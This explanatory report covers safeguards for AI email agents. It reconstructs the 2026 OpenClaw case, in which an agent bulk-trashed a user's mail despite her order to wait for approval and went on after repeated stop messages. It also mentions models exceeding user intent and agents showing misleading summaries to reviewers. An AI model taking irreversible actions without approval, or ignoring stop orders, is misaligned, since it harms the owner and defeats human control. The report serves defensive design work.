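# Safeguards against irreversible actions by AI agents with email access

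## How an email agent works, and the inbox deletion of February 2026

An email agent is a program that uses a language model to manage a person's mailbox. It searches and sorts mail, drafts and sends replies, and archives or deletes what looks unimportant. Older mail filters follow conditions set in advance, whereas an agent's owner describes what they want in ordinary language and the model works out the steps. A well-known example in early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computer and control from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its website opened with the claim that it "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar", as Ahmed noted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

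An agent can empty an inbox in the time its owner takes to read a few notifications, and some of its actions, such as sending a message to the wrong person, cannot be undone. People who set up these agents usually forbid some actions outright, require the agent to ask before taking others, and tell it to leave a message alone when it cannot tell what they would want. How well these safeguards work depends a good deal on where in the system they are implemented.

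### One message through the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that runs the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and stores the conversation.

Suppose a mailbox owner asks the agent over WhatsApp to archive last week's newsletters. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the first steps OpenClaw takes. A WhatsApp adapter converts the message into a standard form containing the sender, the text, any attachments and some data about the channel. The harness assigns the message to a session, a continuing conversation with its own history, and places it in a queue because a session handles one message at a time. The harness then combines the standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message into the text that the model will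 work from.

Given all this, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that the harness can execute, in this case to search the inbox. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation (say, twenty subject lines with their senders), and runs the model again. The model picks out seven newsletters and produces a second tool call to archive them. The harness executes that call, adds the outcome, and runs the model once more. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply ("I archived seven newsletters") instead of a tool call. The harness sends the reply to WhatsApp and saves the session. *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, describes the same sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming, and persistence.

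The model may make dozens of tool calls between the owner's message and its final reply. The loop pauses for approval only if somebody has built a pause into the harness, or if the model has been instructed to ask and happens to produce a question instead of the next tool call. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so every deletion passes through the harness, which can block it. The current OpenClaw documentation describes a point just before each tool call where added code can inspect the request and block it.

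There are two ways to restrict an agent. A written rule is a prohibition or condition in ordinary language, such as "never delete anything without asking", and it works only as long as the model follows it. An enforced limit is a restriction in the harness, the mail service or the account's permissions, so it applies regardless of what the model outputs.

### Where a written rule can sit

An owner can put a written rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation. OpenClaw assembles this prompt from a base text, descriptions of the agent's skills, and files in its workspace. The owner can also type the rule into the chat as a user message, or put it in a memory file, a text file on disk that outlasts the conversation and that the agent can edit. One such file in OpenClaw is MEMORY.md.

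The model receives everything as text: its instructions, the chat, and the contents of each email the agent has opened. These differ in how long they last. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and all of these inputs share that space. A big inbox can fill the window in a single session.

When that happens, the harness has a model replace the older part of the session with a short summary. Developers call this compaction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces OpenClaw's compaction prompt, an instruction to write "a compact, factual summary" and, if an older summary exists, to remove stale, duplicate or superseded details.

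Whether a rule survives compaction intact depends on where it is stored. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes how this works in another harness, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the project's main instruction file and its automatic memory from disk. Instructions from files deeper in the project are summarised with the conversation, and are reloaded only when the agent next accesses a matching file. A rule that the user typed into the chat has no copy on disk that the harness can reload as an instruction, so it survives only if the summary includes it.

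### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is a director of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. In early 2026 she was running the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks she had tested it on what she called her toy inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and then waited for her approval. This worked, and by her own account she became overconfident. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her calling what happened next a "rookie mistake".

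She then moved the same workflow to her real inbox, which held personal mail and was far larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old messages in some other accounts when she added this one. She told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to".

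The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent's commands and her messages in one chat. The agent was running terminal commands, including a search that fetched inbox messages twenty at a time. In one command, it wrote the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not already on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the next commands came after these messages. In their comments, the agent wrote that it would get all the remaining old mail "and nuke it", and keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

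She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, which worked.

Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act on anything until she approved, and told it that she had only been able to stop it by killing the processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the reply, which began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". The agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan or getting her approval, and it apologised. It also said it had added a "hard rule" to MEMORY.md to show the plan, get explicit approval and only then execute, with no autonomous bulk operations on email, messages, calendar or anything else external.

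A rule is better placed in that file than in a chat because it survives compaction there. But it is still a written rule, and the file does not enforce it.

According to Ahmed, Yue's post of 23 February drew nearly 10 million views within two weeks. Speakers debated it on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. The press accounts all draw on that one thread, so having many of them adds little evidence. The screenshots show the commands, the failed orders to stop and the agent's later reply. The evidence for the original instruction is Yue's own quotation of it. These sources don't establish why the agent broke that instruction.

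Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary lost her original instruction. This explanation fits the facts well. She had given the instruction in the chat, where it was most vulnerable to compaction, and the toy inbox had presumably never been big enough to fill the context window, so weeks of good behaviour there could not have revealed the problem. There is also some experimental support. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a controlled repetition of the case, found no deletions before compaction and unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 continuations after it. This evidence makes her account credible but can't confirm what happened in her session. The summary that the harness produced that evening could, but it is not among the posts that the press quoted.

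A rival explanation is that the agent's files contained instructions to be proactive. When another user suggested this, Yue answered that she had deleted all such lines she could find before the incident, that she might have missed something, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". The two causes could also have worked together. If the summary omitted the rule while the system prompt still encouraged initiative, the model would have had a reason to act and no reason to wait. The agent's other work in the session may have contributed too. If Tom's Hardware is right that it was archiving mail in other accounts with Yue's permission, the summary could easily have kept "archive old mail" as the task and dropped the exception for this one inbox. That last step is conjecture, but it shows how a summary could describe most of a session accurately and still be dangerous.

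The agent replied that it remembered the rule, which appears to contradict the compaction theory but is weak evidence against it. Yue's question had just restated the rule in full, putting it back in the model's context, so the agent could have given the same answer even if it had lost the instruction earlier. There is also no reason to suppose that the model had access to what its context had contained at the time of the deletions.

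The agent's reply is more trustworthy about what it did to the mail, because the screenshot supports it. The agent wrote that it had "trashed and archived" emails, and the command in the screenshot was also to trash them. Most retellings describe deletion instead. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, wrote of "mass-deleting", and Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Barcelona audience that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, refers to data loss. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports in one paragraph that the agent deleted all the Meta director's emails and in another that it trashed and archived hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more cautious,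 stating that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

The damage depends on whether the agent archived or deleted the messages. An archived message leaves the inbox but stays in the account. The commands targeted Gmail, where a user can restore a deleted message from the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Unless something also emptied the trash, Yue could probably have recovered most or all of her mail. There is no report of whether she did in her quoted posts or in the press accounts and database entries named above. The figure of "hundreds" seems to come only from the agent's reply.

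The stop messages probably failed because the harness did not recognise them, rather than because of compaction. Commenters told Yue, as Tom's Hardware reported, that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" hard-coded, so that the harness itself recognises the word and ends the run. Yue never sent the word on its own. The Indian Express reported that the agent lost the stop command during compaction, but Yue's post concerned her original instruction, and she sent the orders to stop only minutes or seconds before the commands that disregarded them. Release 2026.2.24 of the software, which an issue of the Openclaw Newsletter lists alongside the news of her inbox, then added "stop openclaw", with or without trailing punctuation, and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the recognised phrases (OpenClaw, 2026).

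Those are two of Yue's three orders, nearly letter for letter. The notes make no mention of her, so the connection is an inference, but it is hard to read the list and think of anything else. If it is right, the harness had handled her orders that evening as ordinary chat. (Her third order, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the notes even now, and the harness still requires a stop phrase to be the whole message.)

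How the agent handles an ordinary message that arrives during a run depends on its configuration. The current documentation lists four queue modes, "steer", "followup", "collect" and "interrupt", but no account records which one Yue's installation used or whether her version offered the same choice. Her messages may have waited in the queue until the run ended, so that the model never had them in its context while it was trashing her mail. Or they may have reached the model and it continued anyway. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies. In either case, she had no control on her phone that worked without the model's cooperation.

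Much of this will stay unsettled unless Yue publishes the session's transcript, but the case is still useful because it raises three questions that do not depend on the exact cause. The first is which actions should have been impossible for the agent from the start, since it could trash hundreds of personal messages within minutes. The second is what should have happened to the mail before Yue approved anything, since she wanted the agent to list suggestions and then pause. The third is why her instruction failed, even though it was short and clear and had apparently worked for weeks.

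## Which email actions can be undone, and which to forbid

Summer Yue told her agent not to act on anything until she approved. The rule applied equally to labelling a newsletter and trashing hundreds of personal messages. Most of what an agent does in a mailbox is harmless or easy to reverse, and an owner who has to approve all of it saves little time. It makes more sense to sort the actions first and keep the strict rules for the few that need them. The sorting depends on what the mail system does with each command, which isn't always clear from the command's name.

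### What the mail system does with each command

Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, then deletes them permanently. The owner can also permanently delete them sooner by clicking "Delete forever" or "Empty Trash now", and cannot recover them afterwards, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*.

Software that uses Gmail's API, a set of commands Google offers to developers, can also either trash messages or permanently delete them. In *Method*, its reference page for the delete command, Google describes deletion as immediate and permanent and advises developers to use the trash command instead. When the delete command succeeds, Gmail returns an empty reply, so the harness has no record of what the message contained unless it saved one beforehand. A bulk version of the command takes a list of message IDs, but Google doesn't guarantee that the messages existed,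 so an agent that submits 200 IDs can't tell from the reply whether it deleted 200 messages.

In Google Workspace, the version of Gmail for organisations such as companies and schools, an administrator can restore mail that a user permanently deleted within the past 25 days, but not drafts, labels or messages deleted from the spam folder. Ordinary Gmail accounts don't have this option because they have no administrator.

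Sent mail is much harder to get back. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the owner's settings, as Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains. After that "it is not otherwise possible to recall an email", according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The Undo button appears on the screen of a person who has just pressed Send. When an agent sends through the API, the owner may be asleep or in a meeting, so half a minute would not help them even if the button appeared. A harness can give the owner more time by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes or an hour.

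IMAP, the standard protocol mail programs use to read a mailbox on a server, has no 30-day timer. A program first flags a message as "deleted", which it can undo. A separate command, EXPUNGE, then removes every flagged message in the folder, so an agent that flags one message and expunges the folder will also remove any messages the owner flagged from another program. Fetching the body of a message marks it as read unless the program uses the "peek" form of the command.

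In Microsoft's Exchange Online, a message that has left the Deleted Items folder can be recovered for 14 days by default, and an administrator can extend this to 30. Microsoft Graph, the interface that other software uses, has a separate command for permanent deletion, after which the user cannot recover the message. Outlook can recall a sent message, but only from recipients in the sender's organisation.

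The table covers the common actions in Gmail, roughly from harmless to final.

| Action | What Gmail does | How long the owner can reverse it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns the text; a fetch through the API leaves the message unread | Nothing to reverse | Nobody, unless the agent loads a tracking image |
| Apply a label | Adds a tag to the message | Any time | Nobody |
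| Save a new draft | Stores unsent text | Any time | Nobody until it goes out |
| Mark as read | Removes the "unread" tag | Any time, if the owner knows which messages | Senders waiting for an answer |
| Archive | Takes the message out of the inbox and keeps it in the account | Any time | Senders waiting for an answer |
| Move to trash | Hides the message and deletes it after 30 days | 30 days | Senders waiting for an answer |
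| Block a sender | Puts that sender's future mail in spam and deletes each message after 30 days | Any time for the block, 30 days for each message | The sender, who gets no notice |
| Create a filter | Applies an action to every matching message from then on | Any time for the filter; for each message, as long as the filter's action allows | Senders whose mail it hides |
| Unsubscribe | Passes a request to whoever runs the mailing list | No undo, though the owner can usually sign up again | The list's operator |
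| Accept an invitation | Replies to the organiser and adds the event to the calendar | The owner can change the answer, but the organiser may have acted on it | The organiser and other guests |
| Send | Delivers the message | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail's own interface | Every recipient |
| Forward | Delivers a copy of someone else's message | As for sending | The recipient and the original sender |
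| Create a forwarding rule | Copies future mail to another address | Any time for the rule, never for copies already sent | Everyone who writes to the owner |
| Empty the trash | Permanently deletes everything in it, including what the owner put there | Never (25 days for a Workspace administrator) | Anyone who may later need the record |
| Delete permanently | Removes the message at once | Never (25 days for a Workspace administrator) | Anyone who may later need the record |

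If an agent blocks a client by mistake, the client's messages go to spam, Gmail deletes each one after 30 days, and not even a Workspace administrator can restore them. In a company account, an unnoticed block can therefore destroy mail more thoroughly than the permanent-delete command does. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, nobody can recover a discarded draft, so an agent that clears out the drafts folder may delete the only copy of something its owner wrote. Deleting a label leaves the messages intact, but an administrator can't restore the label or its nesting.

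### Reversible in principle

The owner can search for an archived message, but they will only do so if they know there is something to find. Suppose a landlord's email asks for an answer by Friday and the agent archives it on Tuesday as routine. If the owner finds it the following week, they can move it back to the inbox, but they will have already missed the deadline.

The expected loss from one wrong action puts a number on this:

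L = (1 − d)V + dr

Here d is the chance that the owner finds the mistake in time, V is the time they lose if they don't, and r is the time they need to repair it. Suppose the owner loses an hour if they miss a message, so V is 3,600 seconds, and putting the message back takes a minute, so r is 60 seconds.

- If the owner never finds the mistake in time (d = 0), the expected loss is the full 3,600 seconds.
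- If they find it half the time (d = 0.5), it is 1,800 + 30 = 1,830 seconds.
- If they find it 99 times in 100 (d = 0.99), it is 36 + 59.4, or about 95 seconds.

The same mistake wastes nearly 38 times as much time at d = 0 as at d = 0.99. Each percentage point added to d saves about 35 seconds. At d = 0.99, repairs take 59.4 seconds and the remaining losses 36, so making messages easier to restore helps more than closer checking.

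For permanent deletion in a personal Gmail account, d is zero because noticing the mistake doesn't help. For every other action, d depends on how long the owner has to find the mistake. That time ends when the mail system's recovery period expires or any deadline in the message passes, whichever comes first.

As an illustration, say that the owner has a 5 per cent chance each day of coming across a misplaced message. Over the 30 days that Gmail keeps a trashed message, this adds up to a chance of about 79 per cent, and an expected loss of about 820 seconds. An archived message that needs an answer within three days has only a 14 per cent chance of turning up in time, and its expected loss is about 3,095 seconds. The archived message costs nearly four times as much here, although archiving is the more reversible action on paper. (Had the urgent message gone to the trash instead, the loss would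 have been the same, since three days is the shorter limit either way.)

A daily report can do more than a longer recovery period to help the owner catch mistakes. If the agent lists each evening what it archived that day, and the owner recognises the landlord's name, the chance of noticing that message in time (d) rises from 14 per cent to nearly 100. The list has to be short enough that the owner will read it.

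Mistakes made in bulk do more damage but are easier to notice. Suppose an agent clears 500 messages and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is an invented but plausible rate. Using the figures above, the owner loses ten hours if none of the ten mistakes can be found in time, about five hours if half are found, and 16 minutes if 99 in 100 are found. How many the owner finds depends partly on how the mistakes happen. Yue noticed the problem within minutes because hundreds of messages were going at once. The owner gets no such warning when an agent misfiles a single message in an otherwise sensible clean-up, so an agent that makes one mistake a day can go on for months.

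The repair time also varies with scale. If the harness has logged the ID of every message it moved, one command can put the whole batch back, and r per message drops to almost nothing. Otherwise, the owner must separate the messages the agent trashed from the ones they trashed themselves by hand.

The formula counts only the owner's losses, so it understates the harm from any action that affects other people. It also requires a value for V, which nobody can estimate well for a private message that reaches the wrong person. It is therefore more useful for comparing ways of hiding mail than for deciding about outgoing mail.

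### Four tiers

An owner can sort the actions by asking, for each one, whether they could reverse a mistake in practice, whether the mistake would affect other people, how many messages the action could affect at once, and whether a reversible action would do nearly the same job.

If an action is irreversible but a reversible one can replace it, the agent loses little when the owner forbids it. If there is no substitute, a ban would mean giving up the work altogether, so it is better to have the agent ask first. If an action is reversible but can hide a message from the owner, the agent should report it so that the owner can notice a mistake in time to undo it. The agent can take other reversible actions freely.

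| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Forbid | Delete permanently, empty the trash, discard the owner's drafts, delete labels, create forwarding rules |
| Ask first | Send, forward, accept an invitation, unsubscribe, block a sender, create a filter; archive, trash or mark as read in bulk |
| Act and report | Archive, trash or mark as read a few messages |
| Act freely | Search, read, apply a label, save a new draft |

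Some of these placements are debatable. A forwarding rule has no reversible substitute in the mailbox, but an owner rarely needs more than one or two and can set each up by hand in about a minute. A mistaken rule would copy every new message to somebody else until the owner discovered it. An ordinary filter does less damage, but it repeats its mistake on each matching message, and the owner may have forgotten about it by the time the mistake matters. Requiring a single approval before the filter is created takes little effort and could prevent this.

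Even marking mail as read, which seems trivial, should require the user's permission. *Inbox Assistant*, a set of Gmail instructions for agents published on the site skills.sh, says the agent must never do it without asking, because "Unread status is user's to-do list". Many people do use their inbox this way. If an agent marks forty of their messages as read, the messages stay in the inbox, but the user loses the record of which ones still need attention.

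Trashing a few messages belongs in the same tier as archiving only if the owner checks the mailbox at least every couple of weeks. If the owner is away for five weeks, Gmail will have permanently deleted whatever the agent trashed in the first few days. An owner who checks less often should move trashing up a tier or have the agent label messages instead.

The same action can move between tiers when the number of messages changes. Archiving in Gmail means removing the "inbox" label, and in Google's *gmail v1.users.messages*, an older copy of its library documentation, one request can change the labels on up to 1,000 messages. A cautious rule about single messages therefore doesn't limit what an agent can do in one call. The tool behind the skills.sh instructions has a default limit of 50 messages when it deletes by sender or subject, and the instructions add a limit of 500 deletions per session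 and a progress report after every 100. None of these numbers comes from an experiment, so an owner could reasonably set the limit at the largest batch they would be willing to check by hand.

The agent also needs to know exactly which messages it is about to act on. A request to delete yesterday's job alert from LinkedIn can become a command that deletes everything from LinkedIn. To guard against this, the skills.sh instructions have the agent use search filters only to find messages, then delete those messages by ID. The agent then deletes only the messages on the list the owner saw, even if new mail from the same sender arrives before it acts.

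### A ban on deleting and a ban on sending

Permanent deletion and sending are both irreversible, so it might seem natural to forbid both. They differ in what the owner gives up.

An agent doesn't need to be able to delete email permanently, even to clear out a thousand old newsletters. It can move them to the trash, where Gmail will delete them automatically after 30 days. It can also label them "to delete" and archive them, which removes them from the inbox immediately and lets the owner review and delete them later. That might take the owner a minute a month. Since a ban on permanent deletion requires only this time and some storage space, and prevents the one kind of deletion the owner can never undo, there is little reason to lift it even for a very reliable agent.

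Both versions of OpenClaw's workspace instructions apply the same reasoning to files. They tell the agent to prefer `trash` over `rm`, which removes a file immediately. The reason given in *AGENTS.md* is that "recoverable beats gone forever".

Drafting emails for approval can partly replace letting an agent send them on its own. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, has published a recipe for an inbox agent that works this way. The agent sorts about 50 unread messages into four groups (urgent, action required, for information, archive) and drafts replies to those in the first two. The owner approves, edits or skips each draft, and the agent sends only the approved ones. Nylas says this takes the owner five minutes a day.

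Whether the owner should check each draft depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Suppose the agent drafts 20 replies a day and the owner spends 15 seconds checking each, or five minutes in total. If a bad email takes up an hour, as in the earlier example, checking breaks even when it catches one bad email in every 240, or one every 12 days. An agent that makes mistakes more often than that ought to wait for approval. With a more reliable agent, checking might take more time than it saves, at least if the mail is routine and an hour is a fair estimate of the damage. For a lawyer or a doctor, a single misdirected attachment could do far more harm, so checking would be worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

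These figures assume that the owner is available. Arranging a meeting among four people can take a dozen messages, each dependent on the last, and if each has to wait until the owner checks their phone, the exchange takes days. An outright ban, which would leave the owner to open the drafts folder and press Send, would be even slower. It would also remove one of the main reasons for having such an agent, since OpenClaw's website advertises sending email alongside clearing the inbox. Sending therefore belongs under "ask first", while permanent deletion belongs on the forbidden list.

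Delaying outgoing mail is a compromise for routine messages. If the harness holds each message for an hour and notifies the owner, and the owner catches half of the bad ones before they go out, the expected loss falls from 3,600 seconds to 1,830 without the owner having to approve any messages. The delay doesn't help with urgent mail, and it works only if the owner reads the notifications.

### Objections to the delete ban

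Archived mail counts toward the storage that Gmail shares with Google Drive and Google Photos, and an account that fills up may stop sending and receiving email. An agent that only archives makes this more likely for someone close to the limit. But an agent banned from deleting mail can still find the emails with the largest attachments, label them and report how much space they take, so the owner can delete them with a few clicks. If mail has already stopped arriving, 30 days is too long to wait for the trash to clear, and the owner, rather than the agent, should click "Empty Trash now".

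Under European data protection law, individuals can ask a business to delete their personal data, and the business normally has a month to respond. Archiving the messages doesn't satisfy the request, and the 30 days that Gmail keeps trashed mail would use up most of the month. But erasure requests are specific and fairly rare, and someone has to decide whether each one is valid and which messages it covers. The agent can assemble the list, and the person who made the decision can delete the messages.

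Some laws instead require mail to be kept. A party to a lawsuit, or one that can see a lawsuit coming, generally has to keep relevant email, and courts can penalise those that don't. Tax and financial rules also require businesses to keep certain records for years. A ban on permanent deletion isn't enough in these cases, because trashed messages are deleted automatically after 30 days. The owner has to forbid trashing that mail as well. The skills.sh instructions do this for bank statements, tax documents and payment confirmations, which the agent may suggest archiving but must never include in a clean-up. They treat purchase receipts as candidates for deletion after 30 days, which would be a mistake for anyone who claims expenses or might need to return something.

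The message itself doesn't show whether either duty applies. An email about a delivery in March looks the same whether or not the customer has since threatened to sue. An agent that reads only the mailbox can't be expected to detect the threat, so the owner has to tell it which emails are exceptions.

Using the trash instead of permanent deletion answers what will be the most common objection, that people want to delete email in bulk. Somebody with 40,000 unread promotions wants them out of the way, and moving them to the trash does that. In the skills.sh tool, for example, the command is called "delete" and the agent talks to the user about deleting, but the messages go to the trash, and another command restores the last batch. Few of its users are likely to miss permanent deletion.

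An agent can also delete mail permanently without using the banned command. It could create a filter that trashes incoming mail, mark messages as spam and let the 30 days run out, or use a different program on the same computer. The ban should therefore cover any permanent removal of messages from the account, as well as the command itself. Permission scopes, which limit what a connected program can do, can block some of these workarounds. Google requires the broadest scope for its permanent-delete command.

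### What published rule sets allow

The published instructions for email agents broadly agree on restricting deletion. The Nylas recipe doesn't include it. Its agent does nothing more drastic to incoming mail than archive it, and leaves messages in the "for information" group where they are. The skills.sh instructions list "NEVER auto-delete" as a non-negotiable rule and tell the agent to keep any message it is unsure how to classify. A second set of default instructions from OpenClaw, meant for personal assistants, prohibits destructive commands unless the user has explicitly asked for them.

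Longer rule sets are harder to keep consistent. The skills.sh instructions require approval for every change to the mailbox, then describe a "proactive" mode in which the agent archives mail and marks it as read under rules the user saved earlier. These can be reconciled, since a saved rule is a kind of advance approval, but other passages contradict each other. If the user says "Delete everything from X, go ahead", one table lets the agent work through several batches without confirmation, while a list a few lines below requires approval for the first batch in every case. One passage tells the agent to warn that the tool cannot undo archiving, but others give the command that undoes it. The owner can't know in advance which of the conflicting passages the model will follow. Such conflicts are easier to spot in a short table of tiers.

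The main disagreement is about sending. Nylas allows no exceptions, even for a draft that is "obviously fine", and the skills.sh agent never sends or replies automatically. OpenClaw used to be similarly strict. The earlier version of its workspace template required the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, doing anything else "that leaves the machine", or doing anything it was uncertain about. It also forbade destructive commands without asking and included the general rule "When in doubt, ask".

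The newer version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, lets the agent freely do "anything the user asked for", expressly including sending messages, emails and posts on the user's behalf. The agent has to ask first only about public or outbound actions that the user did not request. Likewise, it must now confirm only those destructive or irreversible actions "the user didn't ask for". The newer version also drops the line about asking when in doubt.

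There is a good case for the revision. If someone writes "email Priya that I'll be ten minutes late", the agent has no reason to ask whether it should, because the user has already decided and may have arrived by the time they answer. The old wording also made scheduled work awkward, since an owner who wants a report sent to a colleague at seven every morning doesn't want to wake up to approve it. Nor was the old template entirely consistent, since it let the agent search the web freely even though a web search leaves the machine. And users who are frequently asked for approval they always grant learn to stop reading the requests.

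One argument for showing the user a draft before sending is that requests usually specify little. "Let the team know I'm off sick" leaves the agent to decide who is on the team, which address to use for each person and how much to say about the illness. If the agent sends the email unseen, the user has only a few seconds to recall it. A glance at the draft would catch mistakes such as a wrong recipient.

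The new wording also relies on the model's record of what the user asked for. The old template required an agent to ask before trashing a batch of mail, whatever had happened earlier in the conversation, while the new one requires it to first establish whether the user requested the deletion. If Yue was right about the cause of her own incident, a long session can lose that information. An agent whose summary reads "archive and delete old mail" could trash an inbox and, as far as it can tell, be following the new rule, even though the owner had asked only for suggestions. Incoming mail creates a similar problem because it reaches the model as text alongside the owner's requests. The model may mistake "please forward this to accounts" in a message for a request from the owner.

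The older wording seems clearly better for deletion because a second question takes a few seconds, large deletions are infrequent, and the rule works without any memory of the conversation. For sending, the revision works for the message to Priya but is too loose for the message to the team. An owner editing the template could let the agent send without asking when the owner has named the recipient and said what the message should contain, and have it show a draft when it had to work out either one itself.

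## Asking the user before acting

Some actions, including sending, forwarding and archiving in bulk, need the owner's approval each time, while others are forbidden or left to the agent. A confirmation is the owner's approval of a particular action, or list of actions, before the agent carries it out. It protects the mailbox only if the software waits for the answer and the owner reads the question.

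### Forms of confirmation

The simplest form is approval of each action. The agent proposes one tool call, the owner allows or denies it, and the agent moves on to the next. The owner sees every action in full, but has to answer thirty separate questions when the agent is dealing with thirty old newsletters.

An agent can ask for approval of a listed batch. Before changing anything, it searches for the messages it would archive or trash and lists them together. The user removes any that should stay and approves the rest. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*, a sample task for its browser agent Claude in Chrome, works like this. The user says what to flag (promotions, unopened newsletters, delivery notices) and what to leave alone (mail from real people, anything with an attachment). In the sample answer, the agent has found 847 messages and sorted them by sender, and it asks whether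 to delete them all or keep those from some senders. The user can answer in one sentence. However, 285 of the messages, about a third, appear only under headings such as "Various other retailers", so the user would be approving their deletion without knowing who sent them.

A user can also approve a plan before its details are settled. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, the agent drafts a plan naming the websites it will use and the approach it will take, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Once the user approves, the agent works within the plan and asks again only before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. This suits a task like arranging a meeting, where each step depends on the last, better than a clean-up, where a plan to "archive old newsletters" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a newsletter.

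Finally, the agent can write a draft and leave the owner to send it from their own mail program. This is the only form of asking in which the agent doesn't need the ability to send email.

### Which part of the system waits

Two agents can ask the user the same question before sending an email but offer very different protection. If only the system prompt requires the question, the harness will execute a send call whether or not the model has asked. The model will then skip the question if the instruction is no longer in its context, or if it treats an earlier answer as sufficient.

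In the other approach, the model produces the send call as usual. The harness detects that the call needs approval, stores it, shows it to the owner, and executes it only if the owner agrees. The model can't skip this step because the harness handles the approval request.

As long as the model follows its instruction to ask first, as it did in Summer Yue's toy inbox, the owner can't tell whether the harness also enforces approval. To find out, the owner can tell the agent to send a test message to the owner's own address without asking. If the harness holds outgoing mail, the request for approval will still appear.

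Commercial platforms have moved towards the harness design. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major ones now let an agent pause before a consequential action and resume only on "an explicit, recorded decision". Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two versions of this. In one, the user approves the action as proposed, and in the other, they can change its details first.

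Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a second model, the "Action Safety Agent", that evaluates the actions Gemini proposes and is designed to require confirmation before high-impact ones. The second model can also misjudge an action, but whether the user sees the action no longer depends on the model that proposed it. Email needs less of this judgement than most work because a harness can recognise a send command by its name and a bulk action by counting the messages.

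Newer models won't necessarily ask before acting more reliably. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, although the rates remained low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card, which are safety reports published with the models, cover asking separately, in a section on user confirmations while the model operates a computer.

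### What a request should contain

A good request for a clean-up might read:

> May I move 30 messages from 6 senders to the trash (full list below)? You can restore them until 6 November. If you don't answer by 8 pm, they will stay in the inbox.

Stating the number of messages in the question lets the user notice at once if the agent has selected 300 instead of 30. The question also has to name the specific operation, because "clean up" could mean archiving or deleting. Anthropic's sample question, "Ready to delete all 847", doesn't say whether the messages will go to the trash or be permanently deleted. They presumably go to the trash, because Anthropic's permissions guide bars the browser agent from permanently deleting email.

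*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that vendors show in the permission request whether an action can be undone. The owner can then see which requests to check more carefully.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents working on people's files, and problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The equivalent in Gmail would be a request to remove the label "INBOX" from 400 message IDs, which few people would recognise as archiving 400 emails.

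The harness should build the approval request from the stored tool call, not from the model's description of it. A model may describe the action as archiving seven newsletters when the call includes an eighth message. Someone could also exploit the description. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which an agent presents a harmless-looking summary to a trusting reviewer.

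Before approving an outgoing email, the user needs to see the full addresses, the text and the attachments. ChatGPT makes these available, but may not show them immediately. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer clicked "Details" to read the exact email and then "Allow". Someone in a hurry could click "Allow" without reading it.

If the user doesn't answer a request for approval, the action shouldn't happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the coding agent Claude Code runs without a person available and its safety check keeps blocking it, the software ends the whole process. That would be excessive for an email agent, because the harness can set aside the unanswered request and let the agent continue with its other work.

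### What a "yes" covers

An approval should apply only to the messages on the list the owner saw, as in the skills.sh clean-ups. The harness can save the message IDs with the operation, run exactly that operation once the owner approves, and then discard the approval so the agent can't reuse it. For a reply, the approval should cover one text, one set of recipients and one set of attachments, and any change should require a new request.

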